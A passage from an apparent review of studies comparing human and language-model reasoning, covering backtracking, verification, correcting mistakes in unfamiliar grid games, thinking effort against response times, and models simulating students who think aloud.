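The model results are also based on far fewer failures. People gave 836 wrong answers and 507 right ones. The published averages imply that only about a fifth of the model traces failed, roughly 90 in total, or about six per model.

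Those failures probably came disproportionately from the weaker models, which alone could make checking look helpful. Suppose a strong model checks its work on all 30 problems and gets 27 right, while a weak model never checks and gets 15 right. Of the 42 right answers, 64 percent include a check, compared with 17 percent of the 18 wrong ones. These percentages would be the same even if checking never changed an answer. In the real study, the least accurate model in the wider collection also showed the fewest features in its traces.

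### Problems without a clear answer

Average scores for verification, evaluation and backtracking were lower on the case analyses than on the story problems, and they fell more in models than in people. Verification fell by 0.76 in models and 0.16 in people, evaluation by 0.72 and 0.08, and backtracking by 0.17 and 0.01. People said slightly more about their goals and the limits of their knowledge on the case analyses, while models said less.

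Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work during training on problems with verifiable answers, and so check less when they can't recompute an answer. This is plausible. Averaged over all 30 problems, though, models scored higher than people on verification (0.67 compared with 0.41), so despite their steeper fall, they may score about the same as people on the case analyses.

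The study's first version, which had only 54 human traces, reported that people organised problems hierarchically, dividing them into parts within parts, while models relied on shallow forward chaining, or reasoning step by step from known facts. In the enlarged version, hierarchical organisation scored 0.34 in people and 0.90 in models, reversing the earlier contrast. The first version also claimed that people monitor themselves more than models do. The enlarged version supports only a narrower form of this claim, that the two groups respond differently when problems become less structured.

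### Recovering from mistakes in an unfamiliar game

Games give a solver more feedback than tasks that require a single written answer. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on coloured grids without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The researchers analysed 144 completed games by 64 people who thought aloud, and 119 by models.

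Each model worked inside a harness, a program that helps it remember, test ideas and plan. One harness stores what the model has seen so the model can look it up later, and another turns the model's theory of the game into runnable code.

The researchers recorded three kinds of mistake and looked for later evidence that the player had corrected each one:

| Mistake | People | People who corrected it | Models | Models that corrected it |
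|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false belief about how the game works | 15 | 11 (73%) | 593 | 451 (76%) |
| Trying something that failed to reach its goal | 1,002 | 916 (91%) | 822 | 728 (89%) |
| Pressing or clicking something by accident | 136 | 134 (99%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

One person, for example, believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. They later found that clicking its white end was enough, and said their earlier explanation was wrong.

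The correction rates are similar, although with only 15 human cases, one more correction would have raised the human rate by almost seven percentage points. Both groups also made about seven failed attempts per completed game. The number of false beliefs is very different, with about five per game for models and one in every ten games for people. Liu and colleagues point out that models set out their theories in notes and code, where a false claim is easy to find, while people don't voice every belief. People also said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation, compared with 29 times for models, and in those cases there was no definite theory that could be false.

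Both sets of correction rates are also too high for players in general, because they come only from completed games. Suppose 100 players each form one false belief that they must correct to win. If 60 correct it and win, and the other 40 give up, the true correction rate is 60 percent, but the rate among the winners is 100 percent. In the real data, the rates can fall below 100 percent because players can win despite some mistakes, or correct them without leaving evidence.

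This filter may also have been stricter for people than for models. A person who quit a game or ran out of time couldn't play the remaining ones, and anyone who completed no games is missing from the comparison. Two of the three harnesses completed all but 6 of their 75 games, and the researchers chose the third harness's runs because they were successful. The similar rates therefore don't show that people and models are equally good at giving up a wrong idea.

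The records are better for comparing how players looked for information. Among actions taken at least partly to learn something, 41 percent of people's actions explored an unfamiliar situation without a specific hypothesis, compared with 11 percent of models' actions. In both groups, 49 percent tested a specific hypothesis. But another 36 percent of the models' actions combined several of these purposes, which was very rare in people, so the difference in open exploration may be smaller than it looks.

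The harness can also affect whether a model keeps a correct idea. With a standard harness that carried its notes forward, GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games, and in 55 of 221 cases it later drifted away from a rule it had understood. With a second harness that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, it completed all 25 games and drifted away from a rule in only 4 of 132 cases. This fits the human evidence that going back depends on memory. However, the public records contain evidence that Astra understood a rule in 41 percent of possible cases with the second harness, compared with 78 percent with the standard one, so some of its changes of mind with the second harness may be missing from the records.

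### The same effort by different routes

Another way to compare people with models is to measure how much effort each problem takes, ignoring the words they produce. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues timed people and counted the tokens in models' reasoning traces. They used token counts for models because a model's running time depends partly on its hardware.

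MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports a comparison of people and models on seven types of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid becomes another took the most. Within each type, the models generally wrote longer reasoning traces for the problems that took people longer.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations between trace length and people's response times for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. Within a type of problem, the average correlation was 0.57, so trace length accounted for about a third of the variation in response times. Across types, the correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only seven averages.

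Reading time could produce part of this match, since a longer question takes longer to read and may also lead to a longer trace. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked this with problems that involve finding the best explanation of some facts. Problem length correlated strongly with how long people took (0.67). After the researchers controlled for length, the match between human times and the traces of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, was still highly significant.

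So the match in effort is probably real, but two solvers can spend the same effort in different ways. One might follow a single long line of reasoning, while the other makes three short attempts, starting again after each. Hu and Wang describe a reply to de Varda in which Dujmović compares a bird with a car. Both would take longer to travel further, but we couldn't tell from this whether the car has wings.

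Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, went further and questioned whether the tokens reflect useful work at all. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the traces. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit ones, which take people longer. They suggest that models write more on harder problems because they reproduce a pattern in their training examples, where harder problems have longer solutions.

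Hu and Wang's results weaken this argument without fully answering it. They found that the model's low, medium and high effort settings barely change the length of its traces in arithmetic, so there is no reason to expect those settings to change its accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to the condition with no trace. They also found that harder arithmetic, such as adding three numbers instead of two, produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons used 168 problems, while Vankov and colleagues used only 12 to compare single and double digits.

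Hu and Wang also cite evidence against the idea that models only copy the length of their training examples. Models trained to imitate another model's traces matched human response times less closely than the models they imitated, with an average correlation of 0.34 rather than 0.64. If copying fully explained the match, the imitators should have kept more of it.

Other features of a problem can change how many tokens a model uses. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about three times as much reasoning on a decision when the researchers added a default option.

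### Who keeps going on a failing attempt

An average for each problem also combines correct and incorrect attempts. Wang (2026) reanalysed the data behind the comparison of effort to see which took longer on the same problem, in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation*.

On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models produced longer traces when they failed. The pattern was similar on questions that test intuitive reasoning. Models' successful traces were about 28 percent shorter than their failed ones, but the difference for people was too small to be reliable. On a third task, about relations between things, the result for models depended on how Wang analysed the data, and each model made only five to eight errors.

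Some people evidently gave up on the grid puzzles early. Among the failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. A person who stops early can save effort for a puzzle they are more likely to solve. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no credit for stopping early on a hopeless problem, which may be one reason its failed traces are long.

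The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent. The human data don't identify the participants, so the people who took longer and succeeded may have been more conscientious than those who hurried and failed. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the model figures compare different models on the same puzzle. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same person or model spent longer on the same attempt.

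### Why studies disagree about backtracking and errors

Wang's results agree with most of the research on models alone, which found more backtracking in wrong answers. The 30 shared problems gave the opposite result:

| Study | What it measured in models | Where there was more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hassid and colleagues | Words such as "wait" and "but" | Wrong answers |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Bursts of backtracking | Wrong answers |
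| Wang, grid puzzles | Hedging words, in traces of similar length | Wrong answers |
| Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 30 shared problems | Whether backtracking was present | Right answers |
| Li, Kargupta and colleagues, algorithmic problems in the large collection | Whether backtracking was clearly present | Wrong answers |

The last two rows come from the same researchers and the same scoring system, so the definition of backtracking can't explain why they differ. The difference probably comes more from the choice of problems. Algorithmic problems, such as solving an equation, have a set procedure, and a model that backtracks on one may already have made a mistake. The shared problems include open questions about friendships and difficult cases, where backtracking could mean considering another point of view.

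The scoring system could help explain the conflict with the first two rows. A trace that clearly backtracks once can get the same score, 2, as one that backtracks 50 times, but a word count would give them very different values. Both results could hold if the first return to an earlier step often repairs something and the fiftieth means the model is lost. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's finding that early backtracks weren't a bad sign fits this explanation.

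The shared problems produced only about 90 failed traces from 15 models, so they are weak evidence that backtracking helps. They better support the claim that the link between backtracking and errors depends on the problem.

### Coding model text with human categories

Researchers have also classified models' reasoning using categories from studies of people. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took categories such as reading, planning and verifying from Schoenfeld's videotape studies of students. They added a "monitor" category for remarks such as "But wait, hold on." Human coders labelled 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test.

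In the model's transcripts, planning usually led to implementing, and exploring often led to analysing. Li, Zhang and colleagues see a strong match with human behaviour, but they didn't code any human transcripts for comparison. The finding that every sentence fits one of seven broad categories is also weak evidence of similarity, because nearly any solution to a mathematics problem involves reading, planning and calculating.

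The problems were different too. Schoenfeld chose unfamiliar problems on which students could pursue a bad idea for 20 minutes, while SAT questions are only moderately difficult. To test whether a model abandons a failing approach sooner than a student, researchers would have to give it problems on which its first approach fails.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compared models trained to write reasoning traces with models that were not. The first group often alternated between exploring and checking, while the second spent most of their text carrying out a solution and seldom went back. This difference is only loosely comparable to the one Schoenfeld found between the mathematician and the students he studied, because he measured minutes spent on each activity, and a model can write a sentence of checking without changing what it does next.

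Li, Kargupta and colleagues found a closer parallel in how solutions begin. In their large collection of traces, models most often started working towards an answer straight away, but in successful traces they tended to pick out the relevant facts first, as the mathematician did. Instructions based on the successful traces raised the accuracy of the five strongest models from 59.0 to 64.3 percent but lowered the accuracy of the five weakest by an average of 3.6 points. The instructions described seven features of successful reasoning, so the gain can't be credited to the first step alone.

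Large comparisons depend on language models to label sentences, and the models can make systematic mistakes. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on sentences that people had already labelled, it chose the same label 80.5 percent of the time. According to the published error rates, it labelled about 28 percent of the sentences as verifying, compared with 20 percent for the human coders.

GPT-4.1 also scored the traces for the 30 shared problems, but with different instructions, so this error rate may not apply to those scores. If it recognises checking more easily in neat written text than in a rambling transcript, models will seem to check more than people do. Liu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge when players understood a rule, and found 97 of 100 judgements correct. This kind of review is better at finding wrong labels than moments the model missed.

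The instructions can also change what counts as backtracking. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a model counts backtracking only where the reasoning abandons a path and explicitly returns to an earlier step. The definition used for the 30 shared problems also covers correcting earlier reasoning. If a solver writes 7 × 8 = 54, changes it to 56 and carries on, this report calls the change a revision. The broader definition could count it as backtracking, but the narrower one would not.

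### Models that imitate students

If models could imitate the way people think aloud, researchers could use them to study human mistakes cheaply. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could do this, using 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave the model a student's latest remark, asked it to continue as a novice would, and compared its continuation with what the student said next.

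GPT-4.1's versions were longer and followed much more smoothly from the previous remark. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model set out the whole problem and worked through several steps to a solution. It gave a full explanation even after "Let's get the second hint". Giving the model more information about the problem and the student's earlier work made its remarks slightly more similar in meaning to the student's, but also more unnaturally coherent.

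The model also overestimated how often students would get the next step right. They did so only about 36 percent of the time, but the model gave them an average chance of 69 percent, or 83 percent with the extra information. When it had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success 42 percent of the time, or 56 percent with the extra information. Its estimates therefore depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

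Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from polished expert solutions, which leave out hesitation and false starts. They deliberately used simple instructions and did not train the model on real transcripts, so better imitations may be possible. The results also don't show how GPT-4.1 would reason if it were solving the problems itself rather than simulating a student. But a simulated student who goes straight to the answer is of little use for studying how real students get stuck and go back.

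### Speech against text

Models have learned to write down familiar steps that people leave unsaid, so human transcripts and model traces are different kinds of record, however accurately they are coded. On the 30 shared problems, the median model trace had 475 words and the median human transcript had 326. After the adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 features still scored higher in models. Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may come from what people don't say.

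The adjustment can't correct for this, because it treats a long trace as having more opportunities for each feature, regardless of what the trace contains. A speaker who repeats the question for a minute gets lower backtracking scores than one who says only what is new, even if both backtrack at the same point.

The answer format can also give one side more chances to revise. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes a logic puzzle about choosing which cards would test a rule. People clicked on cards one at a time and then clicked to continue, while the models had to give both cards in a single written answer that they couldn't change.
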